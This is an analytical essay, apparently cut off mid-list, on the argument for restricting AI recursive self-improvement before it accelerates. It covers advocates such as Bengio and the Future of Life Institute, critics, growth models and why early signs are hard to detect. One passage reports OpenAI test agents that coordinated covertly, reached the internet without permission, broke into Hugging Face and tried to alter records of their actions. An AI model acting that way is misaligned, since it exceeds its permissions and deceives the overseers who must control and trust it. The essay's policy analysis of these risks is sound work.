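# The point-of-no-return argument for restricting AI self-improvement before it speeds up

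## What the argument says and who makes it

Advocates of the point-of-no-return argument want governments or companies to bar AI systems from building their own successors, and to do so before AI visibly speeds up AI research. They expect that by the time anyone can see the speed-up, people will have neither the time nor the control to respond. Computer scientists, campaigners and a few officials make the argument, some cautiously and others to demand an immediate halt. Critics object that no evidence could disprove a danger if the proof of it always arrives too late.

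The restriction would apply to the work of developing AI systems such as ChatGPT or Claude. Developers take a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and train it on a vast body of text until it predicts that text well. A training run can take three months or more. In a further stage, called post-training, the model attempts problems that a computer can mark, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Much of the labour takes place outside these large runs. Researchers think of changes to the data, algorithm or code, test them in small experiments, and debate with colleagues whether the results justify including them in the next model.

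AI systems now do a good deal of the work of developing AI, which can range from writing code to choosing experiments. This is called AI research automation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give figures from AI companies in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose more than twenty authors include university researchers and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising only in broad terms, and by August it did 26%. Google reports using AI, to different degrees, in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas. These reports come from the companies themselves, and the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure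 how much of the thinking it does. GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model when Chan and colleagues wrote, still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build still better ones. Whether it has begun depends on how much the AI systems must contribute for the process to count as RSI. Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic and once led OpenAI's work on making AI systems do what people intend, announced in January 2026 that "the recursive self-improvement process has begun", in a remark quoted by Common Dreams. Yet OpenAI has said that fully autonomous RSI, in which AI systems design and build their successors without human direction, is not happening today, and Anthropic has said much the same of its own systems, according to BOL News. These claims can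 both be true, and much of the public dispute over RSI comes from people using the same term for what Leike described and what OpenAI denied.

"Point of no return" also has more than one meaning. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) uses it for the trigger of a runaway in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. There it means a discrete point at which growth becomes very rapid and at which, if people lose control, they cannot get it back. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, use it for the stage at which safety measures go out of date faster than people can develop new ones. A runaway might begin while someone can still switch off the data centres, and people might lose control of AI systems without a runaway. The argument is about losing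 control, so the relevant meaning is the moment after which people can no longer stop or correct the process, whether or not harm has yet appeared.

### Five premises and a conclusion

Few advocates set the argument out in steps. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. AI-driven research can become self-sustaining. Better systems do research faster, the research produces better systems, and progress keeps accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues expect software to be the quickest route, because a company can put an improved system back to work almost at once, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.
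2. Clear signs come late. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so a lot of automation could happen out of outsiders' sight. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that developers could cross the threshold without noticing it themselves.
3. Oversight weakens as the process runs. People who no longer do the research lose the occasions to catch problems and, after a while, the expertise to recognise them.
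4. A response takes longer than the time left. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. Grey and Segerie imagine a far more extreme case, in which officials need days or weeks to understand a threat that a superintelligent system carries out in hours.
5. Nobody can undo the loss. After a failure of this kind there is no second attempt in which to apply the lesson.

Therefore, the advocates conclude, restrict first, before the acceleration shows up in anyone's measurements.

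The argument depends mainly on the warning time, the interval between the first clear sign and the point of no return, being shorter than the time needed to respond. Premises 1 to 3 give reasons for thinking the warning time is short, and premise 4 claims that a response takes longer. If a clear sign came three years before the point of no return and an effective law took one year, the case for acting before a clear sign appears would fail, however permanent the loss might be. Premise 5 explains why missing the window would be worse than an ordinary regulatory delay. None of the five premises addresses the harms of restricting too early, so an advocate also has to believe that those harms are acceptable.

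Chan and colleagues accept nearly all of this argument without accepting its conclusion. They write that once an intelligence explosion begins (their term for AI progress so fast that years of advances fit into months or less), "the window for action may close", and that such progress would outpace normal policymaking. But they also call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they ask governments to set up rules, auditors and emergency powers in advance and activate them as the evidence comes in.

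### From Good to the Future of Life Institute

The first premise is much older than the rest. In 1965 the mathematician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Grey and Segerie quote. Good opened the same paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he did not conclude that anyone should hold back.

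The worry about reaction time appeared in company documents decades later. In February 2023 OpenAI, which was trying to build artificial general intelligence, wrote in a statement on its plans that a system able to accelerate its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that a slower take-off would be easier to make safe. It suggested that developers might need to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments. These claims cover premise 1 and much of premise 4.

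A year later, in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance. This wording still allows extensive use of AI in the laboratory, as long as people approve each step and take part in it.

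In September 2026 the argument moved from workshops into general politics. The immediate cause was an incident that July, when OpenAI set about 1,200 AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Because the agents were taking tests rather than building successors, the incident bears on whether people can oversee many AI systems at once, but hardly at all on whether AI research can speed up beyond human control.

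Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, discussed such incidents in a post of 11 September. BOL News reported that he called for a ban on fully autonomous RSI, arguing that AI systems should not independently develop more capable successors if doing so could take them beyond meaningful human oversight. A few days later he told the AFP news agency that the world needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms, in an interview The Straits Times published as *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. He also expressed premise 4, saying "Society needs time to put in place what needs to be put in place".

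The Future of Life Institute went further. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), the institute's 28 September response to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier AI, backed an appeal by Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief. Brakel, who directs the institute's policy work, wrote that countries should press companies to limit the use of RSI immediately, until researchers have found out how to make it safe. He also wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. His version would reverse the burden of proof, so that companies would have to wait for a demonstration of safety instead of regulators having to wait for a demonstration of danger, as they do now.

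By November the institute was targeting Anthropic alone. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) carries remarks by its president, Anthony Aguirre, who wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement (RSI) at once and to push for laws that make its competitors stop too. The institute cites the company's own disclosures, including that Claude writes over 90% of its own code, and a near-doubling in the pace of development that METR, an outside evaluator, had reported. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in September that RSI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

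Aguirre claims that "most experts" believe people would lose the ability to monitor, understand or control systems that improve themselves autonomously, but he cites no survey. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, which Hastings-Woodhouse uses, 53% of respondents gave at least even odds to a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. This figure, though now old, is striking support for premise 1, but the question was about speed, not control.

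### A narrow demand and a broad one

These statements differ in scope. Bengio's ban and the Beijing red line both amount to the narrow demand that no AI system should build its successor without human direction. The broad demand is that AI should not help with AI research at all, or should help only under tight limits.

Much of the narrow demand's appeal is that it would require companies to change little at present, since by their own account none of them does what it forbids. One weakness is that if automation rises gradually, as Anthropic's figures suggest (from 1% of the work to 26% in about five months), there may be no day on which a laboratory passes from assisted to autonomous research. A manager who signs off on experiments she no longer understands would satisfy the letter of the rule, but according to premise 3 her approval will mean less over time. An advocate who takes premise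 3 seriously therefore has a reason to move towards the broad demand.

The broad demand would cover the gradual speed-up as well as the point of no return, but it would also be more intrusive. It would affect the daily work of every leading developer, and someone would have to decide whether a programmer's autocomplete counts. The Future of Life Institute is not always clear about which demand it is making. Aguirre describes the danger as systems that "autonomously improve themselves or build their own successors", which fits the narrow demand. But the evidence presented with this description, the code share and the measured speed-up, concerns people working with AI assistance, which only the broad demand would stop. Brakel's call to "limit the use" of RSI could mean either.

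Chan and colleagues, again including Bengio, describe intermediate measures. They say policymakers should consider capping how far capabilities may rise within a given period, confining some automated research to networks with no outside connection, and preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. These measures don't require anyone to settle whether a laboratory has become "fully" autonomous, but they do require knowledge of what happens inside it, which governments mostly lack.

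### Who disagrees

Opponents of the argument include President Donald Trump, who dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes" on 14 September 2026, The Straits Times reported. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology whose effects will spread over decades, and they would rather make institutions resilient than restrict development because of speculative risks.

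Others object more to the proposed restriction than to the warning behind it. In public reactions to Bengio's call collected by BOL News, some people doubted that any government could enforce a ban that depends on monitoring training systems and computing infrastructure worldwide, and some feared it would harm innovation. Supporters of continued development say a restriction would delay advances in science and medicine. Slides on the California State Assembly's website describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

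Even among people who worry about AI, the usual reply to the point-of-no-return argument has been that the change will be gradual. Systems will become a little more useful to researchers each year, and people will notice in time to step in. Hastings-Woodhouse attributed this view to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then working for the US government, who thought runaway progress was possible but a gradual speed-up more likely. In September 2026, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* reported that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The gradualists have lost a prominent supporter, but his change of mind does not show that they are wrong about how much warning people will have. That depends on how AI research speeds up and what people can see while it does.

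## When AI-driven research becomes self-sustaining

Premise 1 rests on a feedback loop, which is common in technology. Better steel makes better steel mills, and faster computers help engineers design computers. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, treats AI improving AI as one example of such a loop and examines the conditions under which any such loop makes growth accelerate. Most technologies have contributed to their own improvement without runaway growth. Whether AI progress accelerates depends on how much further improvement each gain produces.

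### Once around the loop

As a company's AI systems get better at writing code and running experiments, the company gets more research done, as if it had hired more staff. The gain depends on what else the work needs. A programmer who codes twice as fast but spends most of the week waiting for experiments to finish will not double her output.

More research effort produces better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures this progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing to reach a given level of capability. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so the same effort may improve algorithms less each year.

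With better algorithms, a company can use the same chips to train a more capable model or run more copies of one as capable as the last. Either way, the next round of research starts with more help from AI.

Suppose the algorithms become 10% better. If researchers' monthly improvements then become more than 10% larger, the percentage growth rate rises, and it rises again after the next round. If the monthly improvements become only 5% larger, the growth rate falls, although progress is still faster than it would have been without AI.

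### The simplest model

Suppose AI systems do all the research and computing power stays fixed. Let A be the level of software, so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. Let R be all the research done so far. The simplest model is A = R^r.

The exponent r, called the returns parameter, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling that effort makes software about 2.8 times as efficient if r = 1.5 and about 1.6 times as efficient if r = 0.7.

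In the model, research effort is proportional to A because, with a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers.

The length of each doubling follows from these two assumptions. For A to double, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so every doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it. The AI workforce doing that research is twice as large as it was at the same stage of the previous doubling. Dividing the work by the speed gives 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, which equals 2^((1−r)/r). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. (Integrating dR/dt = cR^r, where c is a constant, gives the same answer.)

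When r is exactly 1, this factor is 1 and software grows exponentially at a constant rate. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes six months, the next four take the following times.

| Months taken by | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd doubling | 8.1 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 3rd doubling | 10.9 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
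| 4th doubling | 14.6 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 5th doubling | 19.7 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| All five | 59 | 30 | 20 |

At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last, and the infinite series 6 + 4.8 + 3.8 + … adds up to about 29 months, so the model would fit infinitely many doublings into less than two and a half years. At r = 0.7, the series has no finite sum. Software still improves a thousandfold, but the ten doublings this requires take almost 27 years, compared with 26 months at r = 1.5.

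The model predicts infinitely good software in month 29, which nobody expects, and it omits much that matters before then. It has no human researchers, so it describes a laboratory that has already automated everything. It also leaves out new chips, any limit on how good software can get, and the time spent training a model before anyone can use it. It treats twice as many researchers as twice as productive, although large teams duplicate one another's work, and it keeps r constant, although r might fall as the remaining problems get harder. Most of these omissions make progress in the model too fast, but one makes it too slow, because the AI researchers become more numerous but never cleverer. Because of this last omission, the philosopher Toby Ord regards models of this type as something of a lower bound in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

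### What researchers think r is

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Simulations for Forethought in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) use values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The loop slows down at the lower values and leads to a very abrupt take-off at the upper ones.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r more directly. If progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take algorithmic efficiency to triple each year. They estimate that research effort has also tripled each year, because headcounts at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the computing available for experiments about threefold. This gives an r of about 1, on the border between the two regimes.

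An estimate so close to the border is hard to rely on, because the inputs are rough. The published figures for algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. If effort tripled each year throughout, those figures would put r anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1. Effort may also have grown much faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If all that extra effort produced no more progress than before, r would be lower than the older data suggest.

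Small errors in r matter a lot. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.6 months at r = 1.1 and 6.5 months at r = 0.9. At r = 1.1, infinitely many doublings would fit into about eight years, while at r = 0.9 growth keeps slowing. All the data also come from a period when people did most of the research. Applying the same r to AI researchers assumes that they run into diminishing returns at the same rate as people do, which nobody has had a chance to check.

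### Automation is not acceleration

The simple model has a generous assumption built into it, that doubling the efficiency of software doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers whose lead author works at METR, replace it with quantities that someone could measure. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three of them:

- the return to research, which plays the part of r;
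- the extra research effort that a laboratory gets from a more capable model;
- the extra capability that a laboratory gets from more efficient algorithms.

If the product is greater than 1, the acceleration sustains itself. The simple model is the special case in which the last two factors multiply to 1, so the condition becomes r > 1.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into a single scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Based on past data, gaining one point takes algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient, which at r = 1 takes roughly 15% more research effort. So the loop breaks even if each new point makes the laboratory's research about 15% more productive. Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its researchers 15% more productive.

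The estimate of the current situation is based on a comparison over a longer period. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster, and a well-known METR trial found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, short of the 15% needed. Multiplying the three terms gives about 0.56, but the condition requires more than 1.

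Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, since engineers were judging their own productivity and engineering is only part of research, so the true average may be well below 9%. But an average over about fifteen months hides any rise during that time, and they believe the return per point has been increasing. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but do not rule out that it will be soon.

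Their conclusion also depends on the estimate that algorithmic efficiency tripled. If the tenfold estimate were right and research effort had still only tripled, the break-even point would fall from 15% to about 7%, and 9% would already exceed it. I would not put much weight on that combination, because faster algorithmic progress probably came with faster growth in effort.

The same paper distinguishes between automating AI research and accelerating AI progress, which public debate tends to conflate. It defines AI research as automatable when AI systems can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Automation alone does not make progress accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, a possibility that Good's 1965 prediction of an intelligence explosion left out. With r = 0.7 and fixed computing power, progress at a fully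 automated laboratory would slow down, as in the table above.

Research can also become self-sustaining while people still choose the experiments. If the number of human researchers stays constant and their AI tools improve fast enough, the product can pass 1. A ban on fully autonomous RSI, the narrow demand that Bengio has made, could therefore allow a self-sustaining process, and it could also stop an autonomous process that would never have run away. Advocates of the narrow ban may accept both results because their concern is human direction, but they need a reason other than acceleration for limiting the ban to full autonomy.

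Forecasts differ in the same way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and practised forecasters 8%, that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. These forecasts don't contradict each other, because Clark's is about automation and the METR panel's are about speed. The panel's forecasts are also over a year old.

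### Delays and the length of a cycle

Before an improvement can help further research, somebody has to test it, put it into a training run and release the new system to researchers. The simple model leaves out this delay. Burtsev (2026) adds it in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* and derives a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. This number is the research gain from better AI, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives testing and integration, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles, and below 1 its effect fades. In the simple model, with no delay and no losses, the number equals r.

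In this model, more staff, money or chips can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so a laboratory can advance rapidly while below the threshold. It can also cross the threshold while progress still looks ordinary. The delay limits how fast any amplification can go. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an improvement grows at most 1.5-fold every six months, however many researchers the laboratory adds.

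Burtsev illustrates this with scenarios, which he does not offer as forecasts. Without feedback, human-level AI arrives in 24 years. Weak feedback that never crosses the threshold shortens the wait by less than three years. A modest crossing shortens it to about 13 years, even though the reproduction number drops back below 1 well before then. With the strongest feedback, human-level AI arrives in 4.5 years and something far more capable less than six months later. No data establish how strong the feedback is, so the scenarios show what could follow from each assumption but not which assumption is true.

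Several laboratories can each be below the threshold for self-sustaining research but together be above it, if improvements made by one quickly raise the productivity of the others. Under a restriction that applies to each laboratory separately, a regulator might therefore miss a self-sustaining loop between them.

Ord calls the time one cycle takes the generation time. He shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date, as it does at r = 1.5 in the simple model, only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period, so growth cannot reach infinity in that period, however much each cycle adds.

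In the worked example, with r = 1.5, the fourth doubling takes three months, about as long as a large training run, and the tenth would take about three weeks. Developers could keep up that schedule only with improvements that need no new training run, such as changes to the software around a model. Ord notes that some such changes take seconds, but he expects gains from them to run out if the model itself stays the same. In the scenario he favours, growth speeds up as machines take over the work, settles at a fast but steady exponential rate once the cycle can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

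This removes the most dramatic version of premise 1 but leaves a worrying one. Ord points out that if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### What could stall the loop

The most common objection to a software runaway is that researchers need computers as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work that never went directly into a product. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend much of their time waiting to use them.

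The simple model can account for this. Suppose experiments hold up research, so that doubling software efficiency raises useful research effort by only 41% instead of 100%. At r = 1.5, the second doubling then takes 6.7 months instead of 4.8, and growth slows. Growth would accelerate only if r exceeded 2.

Those who expect runaway progress can answer that better algorithms also let experiments use less computing, and that better researchers waste fewer experiments. This holds if small experiments are a good guide to large models. If laboratories have to test each idea at nearly the full size of the next model, more efficient algorithms help much less. The one attempt to estimate how far research labour can replace computing used changes in their relative prices and was inconclusive.

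A related difficulty is that algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest training runs, at about 2.5-fold a year, than for small ones, at 1.5-fold. Some improvements may therefore pay off only when there is enough computing power to exploit them. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues set out, capability stops rising once algorithms have advanced beyond what the available chips can exploit. They also offer another explanation, that developers found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. Laboratories with fixed computing power would have had reason to look for different ones.

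Data could also slow the loop. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and better filtering of existing text looks like a one-time gain. But other researchers have found that most algorithmic advances let models get more from the same data, and AI systems may learn to design practice problems for training later models.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. AI is likely to be much better at some parts of model-building than others, especially those where a computer can check the result. If half of a laboratory's computing goes into a process that AI can't improve, perfecting the other half will at most double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think narrow skills, such as optimising code, are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad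 abilities. An AI that got steadily better at making training cheaper might still be poor at judging which research directions are worth pursuing. They add that a narrow system might discover a method of learning that makes later systems broadly capable, in which case the acceleration would spread beyond narrow skills.

Any runaway will presumably end eventually as the remaining problems get harder. In Burtsev's model, the reproduction number falls to zero as a research approach nears its limits, although a new approach can start another episode. Estimates of how much improvement is possible before those limits are close to guesses. For their simulations, Davidson and Houlden relied partly on asking people how far software efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain. In a discussion with readers, one of the two agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range they had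 used, and that a wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions. For someone worried about control, a loop that stalls after a hundredfold improvement is much more reassuring than one that stalls after a billionfold improvement.

More capable systems earn more revenue, which buys more chips, so a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself on fixed computing power might still do so, more slowly, through the economy. But local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues list such political barriers among the best evidence against acceleration. This evidence does little to help critics of restriction, because it implies that restrictions will prevent acceleration.

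### What is left of premise 1

Premise 1 holds that AI-driven research can become self-sustaining. This is possible in the models, but it isn't guaranteed, even if AI replaces every researcher. The one calibration against recent data put the feedback loop at a little over half the required strength, with large margins of error in both directions, and nobody has shown that the threshold can't be reached.

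A tenfold speed-up would leave officials far less time than they have now, even if it depended on a constant supply of new chips. An advocate might therefore reply that the argument doesn't depend on a runaway. But the two cases call for different responses. Below the threshold, progress tails off if computing power and staff stop growing, so a government that acts late can still slow it by limiting that growth. Above the threshold, progress keeps accelerating on the chips that companies already own, so a government would have to restrict how they use them.

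The Future of Life Institute cites a near-doubling in the pace of development against Anthropic. This is evidence that AI speeds up the work, but it doesn't show whether the work would keep accelerating without new chips or staff. To learn that, someone would have to find out how much more each new model adds to research than the last one did, and whether that addition is growing faster than the problems are getting harder.

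## Why the first signs are hard to read

Premise 2 is that clear signs of AI-driven acceleration come late, and there are three reasons to expect this. A speed-up produces only a small signal at first, companies see that signal before anyone else does, and people who see the same signal disagree about what it means. Better measurement could shorten the first two delays but may do little about the third.

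### How long a speed-up stays hidden

Suppose an index of AI capability, something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, has been rising 15 points a year when AI starts to speed up research. Individual models scatter around the trend, so observers can't treat every high score as a change of pace. Assume, for illustration, that they need a gap of 4 points between the actual score and the old trend before they are sure the pace has changed. If they needed 8, every waiting time in the table below would double.

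If progress speeds up by 20%, from 15 to 18 points a year, the gap from the old trend widens by 3 points a year and takes 16 months to reach 4 points, when observers are sure of the change. If progress doubles to 30 points a year, the gap widens by 15 points a year and observers are sure after about three months.

| Speed-up | Points per year | Months until the gap is 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.5 | 32 |
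| 20% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 6.4 |
| 100% | 30 | 3.2 |
| 200% | 45 | 1.6 |

Small speed-ups go undetected for much longer than large ones, but the extra progress that can build up unnoticed is limited. In every row, observers become sure when the index is 4 points ahead of the old trend, which is about three months of ordinary progress. A 20% speed-up that nobody can confirm for 16 months has put progress only three months ahead by then, and a critic can fairly ask why that should justify a ban.

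Advocates would answer that the speed-up won't stay constant. If the pace doubles every year, observers are sure after a little under ten months, when progress is 74% faster than before, and the pace reaches ten times its old level two and a half years later. If it doubles every six months, observers are sure after six and a half months, but the tenfold pace arrives only 13 months after that. They detect the faster acceleration sooner but have less than half the warning time. In this example, most of the danger comes from what happens after detection.

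Real indexes change only when a company releases a model, so the evidence for a doubling that should show within three months might be only one or two new scores. The cause of a gap would also be unclear, since an unusually large training run could produce the same gap.

The size of the gap also doesn't show whether the process can sustain itself. In Burtsev's criticality model, research can pass its threshold while progress still looks ordinary. In the simple model from the previous section, at r = 1.1, just past the threshold, the second doubling of software efficiency takes 5.6 months instead of 6, which is about 7% faster. If the pace rose no further, it would take more than three years for the speedup to show in the example's index.

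### What outsiders can't see yet

AI companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice, drawing on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) attended by people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. An unreleased model can help to build its successor while every public chart still ends at the previous release.

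METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, covered three models that the company had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their training runs finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October. The first model had therefore been out of public view for at least three months, about as long as it takes for a doubling to show up in the example's index. An outsider could have needed six months or more to become sure of something that staff might have noticed in three.

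Leaving out internal models can also change the shape of the curve. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos, a powerful model from spring 2026, and otherwise an unchanged pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out.

The delay may also get longer as it matters more. If automated research becomes a competitive advantage, a company has a reason to keep its best model to itself. The CSET report describes a potential "major strategic surprise", in which an enormous acceleration happens in secret and has few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company. Companies' voluntary disclosures are patchy. Many useful measurements are expensive to collect or commercially sensitive, and a company looking for investors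 may prefer to publish the flattering ones. As of January 2026, the new transparency rules in the European Union and California barely covered research automation.

This delay would be the easiest of the three to shorten without restricting research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the laboratories. He thinks reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture. Governments could require confidential reports, although some workshop participants warned that strict legal duties might make companies more guarded than they are in informal talks. An advocate of early restriction can reply that nobody has yet set up such access across the industry, and that it wouldn't help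 if developers failed to recognise what they were seeing.

### Why more data may not settle it

The workshop's participants mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards systems far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute, because the groups make different assumptions about how AI research works.

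In one scenario, AI takes over a growing share of research work, and the productivity gain over unaided researchers grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. In another, automation rises just as steadily, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, and progress fizzles out.

A third possibility is that the parts of the work AI can't improve hold back the whole, the limit described in the previous section, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Finally, automation might keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so that research speeds up while people remain central to it.

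All four are compatible with the early evidence. A laboratory where AI writes 80% of the code might be on its way to full automation, or it might be approaching the part that AI can't do. No one could tell which until AI had either automated the remaining tasks or failed to.

Sceptics and believers in acceleration can each explain evidence that seems to favour the other side. When the workshop met, the best models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, which a sceptic could take as a sign of limited general intelligence. A believer could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would catch up as soon as the tools improved. AI was also automating more and more research tasks, which a believer could expect to speed up the automation of the rest. A sceptic could answer that AI was taking the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so rapid progress only meant reaching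 the next obstacle sooner. Toner and colleagues think it is hard to tell whether a bottleneck nobody has seen is absent or just hasn't slowed progress yet.

Experts can disagree about what even a simple measurement shows. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, applied standard economic models, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He notes that others at METR disagree.

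Participants also disagreed about what would follow outside the laboratory. Some thought that AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at nearly everything else. Others expected it to need a lot of new data, and slow trial and error, before it could do much in fields such as manufacturing or medicine. If they are right, large effects elsewhere would lag behind automation inside companies, which could give governments time to act. The CSET paper suggests measuring how much data new systems need to learn an unfamiliar task, which would provide evidence on this question.

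### The missing fire alarm

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest to warn about superhuman AI, argued in 2017 that people should not expect any clear signal. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored it.

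Yudkowsky argued that people look to one another to decide whether something is an emergency, and nobody wants to look foolish by panicking first. A fire alarm helps more by making it socially acceptable to leave than by informing people about the fire. He thought no event would do this for advanced AI, and that experts would keep calling it distant until very late. He pointed out that even people close to a breakthrough misjudge how far away it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903.

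Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in *Beyond fire alarms: freeing the groupstruck* (2021). She agreed that embarrassment can hold a group back but doubted that AI was unusual in lacking an alarm. Societies face many large problems, such as climate change, without a single event that makes concern respectable. Open letters, expert surveys and official reports partly serve that purpose, and people can learn to act before everyone else does.

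Events have mostly supported Grace on the social question. By September 2026, heads of state were calling for control of frontier AI, and worrying about it in public no longer took much courage. But the point-of-no-return argument relies only on Yudkowsky's other claim, that no observation will bring informed people to agree in time, and not on embarrassment. The CSET workshop gives that claim some support.

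### What the public record showed

The most careful public test of whether AI had sped up came in April 2026, with Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Epoch, the research group that publishes the capabilities index, used four measures:

- its own index;
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that a model completes half the time;
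- an index built from several mathematics tests;
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

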